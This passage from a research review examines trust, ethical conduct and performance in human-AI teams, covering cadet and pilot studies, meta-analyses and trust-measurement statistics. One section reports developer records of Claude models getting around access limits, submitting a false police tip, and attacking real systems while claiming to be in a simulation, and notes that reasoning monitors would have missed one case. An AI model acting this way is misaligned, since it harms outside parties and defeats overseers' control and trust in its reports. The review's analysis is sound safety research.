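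Few studies have tested whether the signs of improvement that pilots asked for restore trust after an ethical violation. In the forty-team experiment by Schelble and colleagues, apologies and denials failed to restore trust, but the unethical teammate offended again after making them. They also failed in the focus-group study reported in *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*. Neither result shows that the pilots are wrong about what would restore their trust. The closest support for their view comes from research on errors, in which users trusted a robot more if it tried to fix the problem.

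In a better test, the AI would commit the same violation in every team's first mission, then behave well in some teams but not in others. Half of each group would also hear a promise to improve. This would separate the effect of the promise from the effect of better conduct. Until someone runs such a test, a cautious designer would let the agent report an improvement only if the crew can check it. For example, the drone agent might report that it can no longer mark a valley as searched without a matching flight track.

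The experiments also offer little support for the pilots' expected leniency towards a young machine, since participants lost trust in unethical teammates within a few missions. But the volunteers met the AI for only one session and had no part in training it, so they had little reason to feel parental towards it.

The near-unanimous wish for an override is harder to interpret. Overseers in the delivery-drone experiment could always reject every action on offer, but rarely did. Pilots are trained to intervene and might do much better. To find out, a designer would have to put pilots in a simulator with an AI that is occasionally wrong and count how often they override it in time.

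## Field exercises and records of deployed systems

Field exercises place an AI teammate in training or equipment that people would be using anyway, sometimes for months. Records of deployed systems, such as incident reports, describe working AI whose failures nobody scripted, which most of the experiments lacked. Researchers have less control over both kinds of evidence. They can rarely repeat an exercise with one detail changed, and an incident report exists only because something went wrong and somebody noticed.

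### Three months with a robot adviser

In *Robots in the moral loop* (November 2025), Tossell and colleagues studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a course on military strategy. They randomly assigned 41 cadets to a robot adviser and 21 to a human one. Both advisers did the same jobs in a simulated command centre, such as gathering intelligence, checking targets and analysing threats. The robot was a humanlike head on a white base. Tossell and colleagues do not say whether software or a hidden person ran it.

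After a final simulation, each cadet read about a hypothetical war and chose one of five options.

| Option | Soldiers | Civilians | Deaths in total (millions, roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All die | All live | 6 |
| 2 | Most die | Most live | 6 |
| 3 | Some die | Some die | 5 |
| 4 | Most live | Most die | 5 |
| 5 | All live | All die | 4 |

The cadets first chose without advice. They chose again after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which pointed to option 5, and a third time after the same adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths, which pointed to option 1. All the advice came as text.

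A graded scale can pick up small shifts that a yes-or-no dilemma would miss, but the steps on this one are unequal, so a one-point shift can mean quite different things. Moving from option 2 to option 3 saves a million lives, while moving from option 1 to option 2 saves nobody overall and only exchanges soldiers for civilians.

Thirty cadets (48%) changed their answer after the first advice, nearly all in the direction it recommended, and the median rose from 2 to 3. Of those 30, 28 (93%) changed again after the opposite advice, and the median fell back to 2. Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people first go along with an adviser and then reassert their own norms. They regard it as a protective mechanism.

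They also report that 14 of the 30 ended on an answer different from their original one, and interpret this as a lasting change that integrated the new advice. However, only one cadet in the whole sample ended up more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start. At least 13 of the 14 therefore finished closer to the second recommendation than they began, which suggests that they kept nothing of the first. The change is also known to have lasted only until the end of the survey.

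A larger problem for the protective reading is that every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order. The second may have worked because it came last, because most cadets already leaned towards protecting civilians, or because their ethics training had taught them to. Some cadets may also have returned to their first answer when asked again, and the study had no group without advice to show how many people do that. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to reverse the order for half of the advised cadets and give a separate group no advice.

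If the cadets returned to protecting civilians because they reasserted their own norms, people offer a team some protection against an adviser with bad priorities. People offer very little if the cadets were following whatever advice came last and changed only because the adviser changed its recommendation.

### Was the robot as influential as the human?

The first advice moved 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser (49%) and 10 of the 21 with a human adviser (48%). In groups this small, the true difference could be around 25 percentage points in either direction, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two advisers were equally influential.

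An equivalence test is the usual remedy. Researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant, and then check whether the plausible range for the true difference lies entirely inside it. A small study usually fails this test even if the two averages are identical, because its plausible range is too wide.

Tossell and colleagues set their margin at 0.75 points and described it as 25% of the scale's range. A scale from 1 to 5 spans four points, so the margin is 19%, which is still generous. If half of the cadets with a human adviser moved by one point each, their average shift would be 0.5, and a robot that moved nobody would differ from the human by less than the margin. The paper also gives no result for the test. The study is fair evidence that a robot's advice can move people on a moral question, but its conclusion that robots do so as effectively as humans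 is too strong.

The two groups of cadets differed more in their written explanations than in their choices. Several cadets with a robot adviser doubted that it could judge moral questions, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody with a human adviser questioned the adviser's capacity for moral reasoning, although one called him an idiot. Yet the robot group changed its answers about as often as the human group. This doesn't prove that people follow advice they distrust, because the cadets who doubted the robot may not have been the ones who changed their answers. But it fits the earlier experiments in which moral doubts about an AI did little to reduce reliance on it.

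At most 8% of the cadets' explanations amounted to "I was just following the adviser". Tossell and colleagues conclude that the cadets were not obeying the adviser unthinkingly. This conclusion is reasonable, though people are often poor judges of what changed their minds. A cadet who writes that option 5 has the fewest deaths may be repeating the adviser's argument without remembering where it came from.

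The three months of collaboration are the study's main attraction, but they contribute little to its findings. All the cadets had them, so no comparison shows their effect, as Tossell and colleagues concede. One cadet with a human adviser could not remember who the adviser was. The dilemma was also a survey question about millions of hypothetical deaths, not a decision within the exercise, which makes the study closer to a scenario experiment with participants who knew their adviser unusually well.

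Tossell and colleagues recommend that a moral adviser present competing values at the same time. In the drone crew, the agent could put the chance of finding the hiker tonight and the risk of losing the aircraft in one message, so that the navigator hears both sides. This seems sensible, but the study didn't test it, because no cadet saw both recommendations together.

### An adviser that people questioned

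*Trusting the Moral Judgments of a Robot* (Momen, de Visser and colleagues, 2023) used Delphi, a working model trained to answer moral questions, as the adviser. Participants questioned Delphi to find out whether it was morally competent and whether they could trust it. Some spoke to a humanlike robot, while others used a web page.

Participants rated Delphi highly on moral competence and trustworthiness, but had little intention of relying on such an agent in future. They also criticised it for not justifying its judgements. Delphi was built in 2021, and current language models readily give reasons, so this complaint is out of date. People may still be reluctant to rely on an AI, since they can like an adviser's answers but want to decide for themselves.

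Compared with the cadets, these participants seem to show the opposite gap between trust and reliance. They expressed trust in the agent but did not plan to rely on it, while some cadets expressed distrust, although the cadets as a group often followed the advice. The measures differ, however. Momen and colleagues asked about future intentions, which people can state without facing a decision, while the cadets had to answer a question with a recommendation in front of them. Tossell worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

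### Trials with medics and fighter pilots

In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran triage trials at two military sites in England, using methods from DARPA's In the Moment programme. Dstl described the procedure in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (March 2026). Researchers first used desktop scenarios and then virtual reality to assess each participant's priorities, such as how much weight they gave to a patient's military affiliation. An AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched or clashed with the participant's. Before learning that the medic was an AI, participants reviewed its decisions and considered whether they would trust it enough to delegate to it.

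This trial reverses the hidden-human study by putting a machine in the role of a person. The concealment is meant to keep participants' opinions about AI out of the comparison, so if they prefer the matching medic, the likely reason is its priorities. But the trial cannot show whether they would delegate to a system they knew to be an AI, and in service they would know. Participants in the experiment by Park and colleagues knew that their advisers were AI systems, and often refused to let any of them act. Dstl could have covered both situations by telling half the participants the truth in advance.

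Dstl does not report any results or the number of participants. The trial may eventually show whether the link between value alignment scores and delegation holds for British medics, but so far it shows only that such a test can be run at a military base.

An autopilot that can manoeuvre in combat would free a fighter pilot for other work, but the pilot would still have to check that it was flying safely. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between the two jobs. Pilots did combat-related tasks during live combat manoeuvres in which an autonomous agent's control of the aircraft was simulated. The researchers measured where pilots looked, as well as their workload, performance and trust, with and without the system. Performance and trust were higher with it, and workload was lower.

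Better performance at a lower workload is a real gain. The rise in trust is harder to judge, because directing pilots' attention does not make the autopilot fly any better. The pilots may have had good reason to trust the arrangement more, since a pilot who can count on timely warnings has less to worry about. They may also have stopped checking unless prompted. Researchers could test this by introducing a fault that the attention system misses and measuring how long pilots take to notice it.

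Pilots might also object to the tracking. In the European aviation survey, an AI that monitored pilots' physiological data was among the least acceptable scenarios. Tracking a pilot's gaze is less intrusive than recording heart rate, but an airline or air force could still use the data to assess the pilot. Designers could reduce this worry by having the system delete the data after each flight, but then investigators couldn't use it either.

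### Agents that worked around restrictions

None of these exercises included a moral failure by a working AI, but developers' own records do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, used link-shortening services to evade limits on their web tool, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

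Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House, and described the real-world impact as minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The impact was minimal partly because of luck and other people's filters. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

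More serious cases came from cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. A separate Anthropic assessment, published in September, covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The instructions in those cases stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

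These models worked alone, so the records contain no evidence of how teammates would have reacted. In the cybersecurity tests, the models also ran without the usual cyber safeguards. The records still show how violations by a working AI differ from the ones researchers script.

In the September incidents, the models were pursuing the task they had received, and Anthropic found no sign of any other goal. The harm came from continuing when they should have stopped. If the drone agent needed a permit to enter closed airspace and used one that belonged to another search party, it would come back with good pictures, and the crew might be pleased with it. There was a hint of this problem in the forty-team experiment, where teams with an unethical teammate had shorter times.

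The crew might also never find out about the permit. Ratings showed that participants in the experiments noticed the violations, whereas the false police tip went unreported for two months. To test whether people discover a violation, experimenters could leave the evidence in a log that the crew might not open.

It is also hard to tell whether a working AI has made an error or a choice. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, the AI partner said which it was, and this determined whether its perceived benevolence recovered. The recorded cases are less clear. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

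In July, Anthropic said that the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September because it had relied too much on what the models had written. It now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and to "recklessness", a willingness to keep going even if this could cause harm.

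This weakens any design that depends on the agent's own account of a failure. An agent that says "I thought it was allowed" might regain a crew's trust even if it had passed over clear signs to the contrary. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and found that the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they would have concluded from the reasoning that no real system was at risk. A navigator who is busy running a search is unlikely to do better. After a violation, the crew needs a record of what the agent did and what information it had, and should treat the agent's explanation as one more piece of evidence.

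### What a case report can establish

A single well-documented case can prove that something is possible or expose a particular weakness. Designers can no longer assume that a capable agent will stop when it cannot finish a task within its limits. None of the instructions in the four September incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack, and one early model broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. An AI teammate should therefore be told its limits and have a way to give up and report that it has failed.

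Cases are much worse at showing how often something happens. The nine runs out of 43 give a rate of about one in five, but only for one model in one kind of test with safeguards off. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that test could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do anything similar, so dividing four by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate. Neither number is a basis for predicting how often a drone agent would enter closed airspace.

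The number of known cases also depends on how thoroughly people search, so a company that reports no incidents may have a safer system or may have searched less thoroughly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed the fourth incident because it had overlooked a set of tests with internet access.

A case report cannot establish a cause by itself because it contains no comparison. Anthropic partly solved this by restarting the models from points within the recorded runs and changing the evidence they saw. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until it became unambiguous. Clear limits may therefore be enough for one model but not for another, and a crew that cannot tell which kind of model it has would also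 need a technical barrier.

In the original run, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the systems were real. In most of the reruns it carried on attacking, so the original outcome may have been luck rather than good judgement. A case report that described only the original run would have made the model seem safer than it was.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of a test that could not be solved within its stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The lower rate suggests progress, but the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to real systems.

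All of these reports come from Anthropic, which built the models and has an interest in how serious the incidents appear. It also has evidence that outsiders lack, and it published findings that reflect badly on its products. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation of the four incidents by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and its assessment of the British tests appeared alongside an independent report.

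### The Minab school strike

The record of one military case from 2026 is disputed and supports few firm conclusions. In February, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by Palantir, had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the deaths at the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

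Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

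The alleged causes could all be true, but they would need different remedies. Outdated intelligence can mislead an analyst who uses no AI. If a warning was ignored, a person or system had detected the problem, and the failure came afterwards. The allegation of over-reliance matters most for the design of AI teammates and is the hardest to verify from outside. An investigator would have to know what the system recommended, what the people reviewing the target could see, and how long they had.

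The reported pace does not answer that last question. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people may have been reviewing targets in parallel, and some targets may have been chosen long before. Early blame also warrants caution, because participants in the bank experiments divided blame between a human and an AI without knowing which had made the mistake. The strike may become useful evidence about reliance on AI if the Pentagon publishes the review times and the age of the intelligence, but for now a guideline that cites it would be relying on an allegation.

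## What reviews show about team performance, and where the evidence is thin

No single exercise or incident can show whether trust and ethical conduct generally make teams perform better, so researchers combine many studies. In a systematic review, they search the literature by fixed rules and describe what they find. In a meta-analysis, they also convert the results to a common scale and average them. The main meta-analyses of teams with an AI average performance results but leave out trust and ethics, which the systematic reviews describe without averaging.

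### Five studies of ethics out of 104

*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, published in May 2026, reviews 104 studies with human participants from 2015 to 2025. The reviewers gave each study one main topic, which was performance for 24 studies, trust for 15 and ethics for five. Three of the five ethics studies appear, from their descriptions, to come from the group that ran the forty-team experiment, including that experiment itself. The review's summary table does not list performance as a topic for any of the five, although the forty-team experiment recorded scores and times.

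In the newest of the five, a Dutch study from 2025, teams did triage in a simulated pandemic. They reported more engagement, more control and closer alignment with the guidelines when the AI only advised, or when people chose which cases to pass to it, than when it decided everything. This finding is about who should decide, and it doesn't show whether a more ethical AI leads to better triage.

Another Dutch study in the review, from 2024, addresses more directly whether trust helps. Signs of an agent's ability and benevolence predicted whether people complied with its requests and how well they performed. Signs of its integrity were less informative, at least in that task.

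The reviewers chose a systematic review partly because it would include an evaluation of study quality, but they made no formal appraisal. They said no single scoring tool suited laboratory experiments, simulations and field studies. Reviewers can address this difficulty by using different tools for different designs. Without an appraisal, a tiny experiment with a home-made questionnaire counts as much as a large one with a tested questionnaire. The review is therefore much more useful for finding out what researchers have studied than for deciding which results to believe.

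### Do ethical teammates improve performance?

In *The Role of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Teammates in Enhancing Team Performance*, a review of 37 papers, Patole (2025) makes the much stronger claim that ethical AI systems improve team performance by reducing ambiguity and making decisions more transparent. This might well be true, since a crew that can trust its drone agent's reports doesn't have to search the same valley twice. But Patole gives no effect sizes and does not say how many of the 37 papers measured performance.

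The cited studies offer little support for Patole's claims about team performance. Patole repeatedly cites the forty-team experiment for the general view that trust leads to better performance, but does not mention that teams scored no better with an ethical teammate. Teams with an unethical teammate were also faster. Patole cites a 2004 article by Parasuraman and Miller for the statement that ethical violations might harm performance, but that article is about the etiquette of automated systems, such as whether they interrupt, and a polite agent can still lie. Patole also reports that Textor and colleagues called for more research on how trust and team performance are related, which suggests that the question is still open.

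The review also excluded conference papers to guarantee quality. This is a large exclusion because computer scientists publish much of their peer-reviewed work at conferences. Of the 104 studies in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, 47 are conference papers, including two of the five on ethics. Among these is the Hawaii experiment, one of the few direct tests of the claim, in which trust was not significantly related to individual performance.

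The search is also hard to follow. The two databases returned 1,304 and 569 records, and Patole reports that 683 remained after duplicates were removed. Removing records that appear in both databases would leave at least 1,304, so Patole probably applied another filter at the same stage. For now, the idea that ethical teammates improve performance is a reasonable hypothesis with almost no direct evidence. A guideline against false reports does not depend on that hypothesis, because people can have good reason to forbid lying even if lying does not affect performance.

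### What people and AI achieve together

The meta-analyses have far more data. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI systems were not generative. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), released in October 2026, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers.

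Both use Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive g means people working with AI did better than the comparison. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| People with AI, compared with | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
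| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. But on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2026 figure for this second comparison comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

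In one experiment in the 2024 analysis, people working with an AI did better than either alone on one task, but worse than the AI alone on another. When sorting pictures of birds, people got 81% right alone, the AI got 73%, and people with the AI got 90%. When looking for fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and together they got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to ignore the AI. The pooled results fit this, with combinations gaining 0.46 where people were the better partner and losing 0.54 where the AI was.

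The two meta-analyses offer designers little evidence about trust because neither pooled it as an outcome, and the 2026 analysis excluded papers that measured only people's experience of the system. The AI usually wasn't a teammate, either. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI was an adviser, giving input to a person who then made the final decision. The 2026 analysis required only that a person and a generative AI work together on a task, so a study of an ordinary chatbot could qualify. It also excluded studies in which a hidden person played the AI, which include the main experiments on unethical teammates.

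Comparing a team with its better partner working alone may not make sense for some teams. The drone agent cannot decide where to search, and the navigator cannot fly by hand behind a ridge, so neither can be scored on doing the whole job alone. The 2024 analysis left out tasks like this.

Experiments in which people and AI do different parts of a task are the closest to teamwork. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues found only three with a fixed division of labour, too few to show a reliable gain. In the 2026 data, dividing the work was associated with better results in both comparisons. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant difference. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human-AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, suggests combining explanations with feedback on whether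 a decision turned out well.

These comparisons are between experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors in 2026 without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for new experiments. The patterns justify trying a division of labour and feedback, but they don't show that either caused the gains.

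Language-model agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis. A model from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. Its results matched 90% of the screening decisions, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. This check is better evidence that the numbers are accurate than that the papers were classified correctly. Shi and colleagues had two language models sort 86 papers twice each, using titles, abstracts and similar details. All four runs gave the same answer about the kind of evidence in 53 papers, but people who read the full texts disagreed with 17 of those 53 classifications. The agents in the 2026 analysis read full texts before including a paper, so they may have classified papers more accurately.

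Pooling studies can also mix different kinds of team. Shi and colleagues compare an endoscopist reviewing videos with AI support to a simulated four-person intensive-care team working with an AI agent. Both count as human-AI teaming, but only the intensive-care study can show whether colleagues speak up to each other when an AI is present.

### From trust to performance

Gill, Cassidy and colleagues (2026) note in *Navigating team trust in the digital age* that several meta-analyses link trust and performance in human teams, though they add that trust in teams depends heavily on context. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because teammates may trust each other more after they have succeeded.

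Trust in an AI teammate can improve performance only if it changes what people do, and the evidence that it does is weak. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. The average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

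Trust and reliance can even move in opposite directions. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews in which students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They thought the experts knew more but found the AI socially easier to turn to. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes how, when a task gets harder, people may rely more on automation because they doubt themselves, yet trust it less because it makes more errors. In fog, for example, the drone crew's photographer might accept more of the agent's judgments about pictures while trusting them less.

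Relying more on an agent helps only if people do so when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore separates reliance from appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Suppose the agent screens 100 pictures and gets 80 right. One photographer accepts exactly those 80 verdicts. Another accepts 80 at random, about 64 of them correct and 16 wrong. Both have a reliance rate of 80%, but only the first relies appropriately in every case.

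More trust can also lead a team to use good information less well. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) mathematically models a worker who combines their own judgement with an AI's. If both judgements draw on the same evidence, such as one blurred picture, a worker who overlooks the overlap counts that evidence twice. Under some conditions, a more capable AI then makes the team less accurate. The level of trust that gives the best accuracy depends on the setting. In a simulation, adjusting trust recovered about 2.6 percentage points of accuracy with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one. No people took part in the simulation, but it suggests why experiments on trust and performance could disagree without any of them being wrong.

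Explainability is only modestly correlated with trust, although explaining more is a popular way to try to build it. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) found a correlation of 0.19, which means explainability accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust. Patole expects explanations to improve performance by raising trust, but if they raise trust only slightly, the resulting gain in performance should be small.

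### How researchers measure trust

Part of the disagreement comes from how studies measure trust. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found thirty measures in research on single operators working with automation, and sorted them into questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals.

Questionnaires are the most common measure of trust, and researchers most often wrote their own. Many of these scales are a single question about how much the participant trusts the system. The most widely used published scale is a twelve-item checklist from 2000, but later studies found that it tends to produce favourable ratings and is less sensitive than some alternatives. Ullman and Malle's questionnaire covers moral trust as well as performance trust, and it lets people skip qualities they think don't apply. That option matters for AI teammates because a forced rating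 of a machine's sincerity may be meaningless.

Behavioural measures of trust include how often people accept advice, hand over a task, check the system's work or take back control. Some researchers use a game with money. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants received 100 points and could send any number to an AI, which received three times that number and decided how much to return. A participant who sent 50 and got back 75 would finish with 125. Larger transfers count as greater trust, but the players knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, so a large transfer may partly reflect a willingness to gamble.

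Bodily signals include skin conductance, heart rate, eye movements and brain activity. Researchers can record them without interrupting the task, but they are hard to interpret. The navigator's heart may race because the agent seems unreliable or because the drone is close to a cliff.

These measures can disagree even if each works as intended, because a questionnaire records an attitude, while behaviour also depends on workload, risk and confidence in one's own skill. Kohn and colleagues cite research by Lee and Moray in which operators tended to rely on automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence. A beginner and an expert who trust the drone agent equally might therefore rely on it differently.

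Trust measures are also hard to compare because they are taken at different times. A questionnaire at the end of a mission depends on memory, while a log of accepted suggestions covers every minute. Response speed is ambiguous because researchers have treated both a quick decision to follow advice and a slow reaction to an alarm as signs of trust. They count the slow reaction because an operator who trusts the automation too much is unprepared when it fails.

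One of the thirty measures of trust is team performance itself. When an AI is never wrong, a team does better the more its human members follow the AI, so some researchers have used the team's score as a stand-in for trust. Such a study can't give reviewers evidence that trust improves performance, because it uses performance to measure trust.

Combining several measures would help, but few studies do so. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) reviews research on whether uncanny-looking agents lose people's trust. Researchers used only self-reports in 46 studies and also measured behaviour in seven others. In five of those seven, participants responded to hypothetical scenarios or static pictures, so only two studies assessed trust from how people behaved towards an agent they actually dealt with.

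### Measuring ethical conduct

Researchers measure an AI teammate's ethics even less directly. In the team experiments, their only measure was participants' ratings of how ethical the teammate seemed.

The coding rules in *From testbeds to high-stakes work* have the same emphasis. They list perceptions of fairness, attributions of responsibility and privacy concerns among the typical signs that a study is about ethics. Only one listed sign, "safety or harm outcomes", clearly refers to something an observer could count without asking anyone's opinion.

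Researchers can measure performance objectively when they have a written rule and a record. A referee who doesn't know which version of the agent a crew had could count the false reports, and a second referee could check the count. If there is no rule for what is right, the researchers would have to ask a panel and report how much its members disagreed.

A team score that leaves out harm to bystanders is not enough to test Patole's claim. Researchers would have to report harm and speed separately, so that readers can see what harm a fast team caused.

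### What forty teams can detect

An experiment can also miss an effect because it is too small. Suppose that researchers give n teams an ethical AI and another n teams an unethical one, then compare the average scores. Measured in standard deviations of the team score, the difference has a standard error of √(2/n). It counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To get a significant result in 80% of experiments, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. The smallest effect that the experiment can reliably detect is therefore

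d = 2.8 × √(2/n).

| Teams in each group | Teams in total | Smallest reliably detectable effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.89 |
| 63 | 126 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 256 | 0.35 |
| 392 | 784 | 0.20 |

The exact figures are slightly higher for the smallest groups, because researchers also have to estimate the standard deviation from few teams. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many teams, and each team in the designs above needs two volunteers who are free at the same time, which is probably why these experiments stay small.

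If the forty-team experiment divided its teams evenly, 20 had an ethical AI teammate and 20 had an unethical one. If team scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the experiment could reliably detect an effect of the AI's ethics only if it changed the average score by about 13 points or more. It would detect a true effect of half a standard deviation only about one time in three. Comparing apologies with denials among the teams with an unethical AI leaves ten teams in each group, so the experiment would usually detect a difference only if it exceeded 1.25 standard deviations.

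Running three missions per team helps somewhat, because an average over missions is less noisy than one score. If a team's scores on any two missions correlate at 0.5, the smallest detectable effect falls from 0.89 to about 0.72 standard deviations of a single mission's score, which is still large.

A null result on team score therefore means that the experiment did not find a difference, and that a very large one is unlikely. If the two groups of 20 teams had identical averages, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about −0.6 to 0.6 standard deviations. For comparison, working with generative AI at all improves people's performance by 0.53 standard deviations on average, though the comparison is rough because that figure is mostly based on variation between individuals, not teams. An ethical teammate could have helped or hurt the teams by about that much without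 the researchers being able to tell.

Researchers would need an equivalence test to claim that ethics makes no difference to the score, and the study of military cadets also called for one. With 20 teams in each group and no true difference, such a test has an 80% chance of showing equivalence only if the margin is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, a difference few people would call unimportant.

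Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they do find. With ten teams in each group, the observed difference must be almost 0.9 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.4, every significant result in the right direction will be more than twice the true size. Journals tend to prefer significant results, so readers may see mostly the exaggerated ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that smaller experiments reported larger gains from AI than bigger ones did, which would fit this pattern, though they found no sign of missing studies in one of their checks.

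In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams of people outperformed teams with a supposed AI that a human expert secretly controlled. The reported statistics imply about 22 teams and a difference of at least two standard deviations. That many teams can easily reveal a difference this large, so the small sample is no reason to doubt that the difference exists, although it may well be smaller than reported.

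### Two teammates' answers are not independent

Two human teammates who shared a mission tend to give related ratings of their trust in the AI. If the AI abandoned an injured person in front of both of them, both ratings will probably be low, and the second adds little to the first. Trust questionnaires therefore provide less extra data over team scores than they seem to, even though both teammates fill them in.

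Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers from each team and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same team. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information. The correction is necessary when a whole team gets the same version of the AI, as in the forty-team experiment. Team scores don't need it if each team contributes one.

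Forty two-person teams give 80 answers. If the correlation between teammates' answers (ρ) is 0.3, the design effect is 1.3, and the 80 answers provide about as much information as 62 independent ones. If teammates always agreed, ρ would be 1, and the answers would be equivalent to 40 independent ones, one per team. With ρ at 0.3, the smallest effect on trust that a study this size could reliably detect is about 0.71 standard deviations, compared with 0.63 if all 80 answers were independent.

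Ignoring the correlation makes chance findings more likely to look significant. With a design effect of 1.3, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them about 9% of the time. Treating answers from several missions as independent is much worse. Two people who answer after each of three missions provide six answers per team. If any two of the six correlate at 0.5, the design effect is 3.5, so 240 answers carry about as much information as 69 independent ones, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 29%. One person's answers usually resemble each other more than they resemble a teammate's, and a multilevel model can estimate the two correlations separately.

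Vaccaro and colleagues had a similar problem in their 2026 meta-analysis because the 1,955 results came from only 451 experiments, so they treated results from the same experiment as related. Readers of a team study should check for an equivalent step, and be wary of a significant effect on trust if the analysis treats every questionnaire as a separate case.

### Who took part, for how long, and with what AI

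Many trust experiments use students and online volunteers, who are not typical of the people who will use AI teammates, and larger samples would not fix this. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited through online crowdwork sites tended to gain less from AI than other participants, so the choice of participants may well matter. A study of students can test whether a false report damages trust at all, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much it would damage a flight crew's trust.

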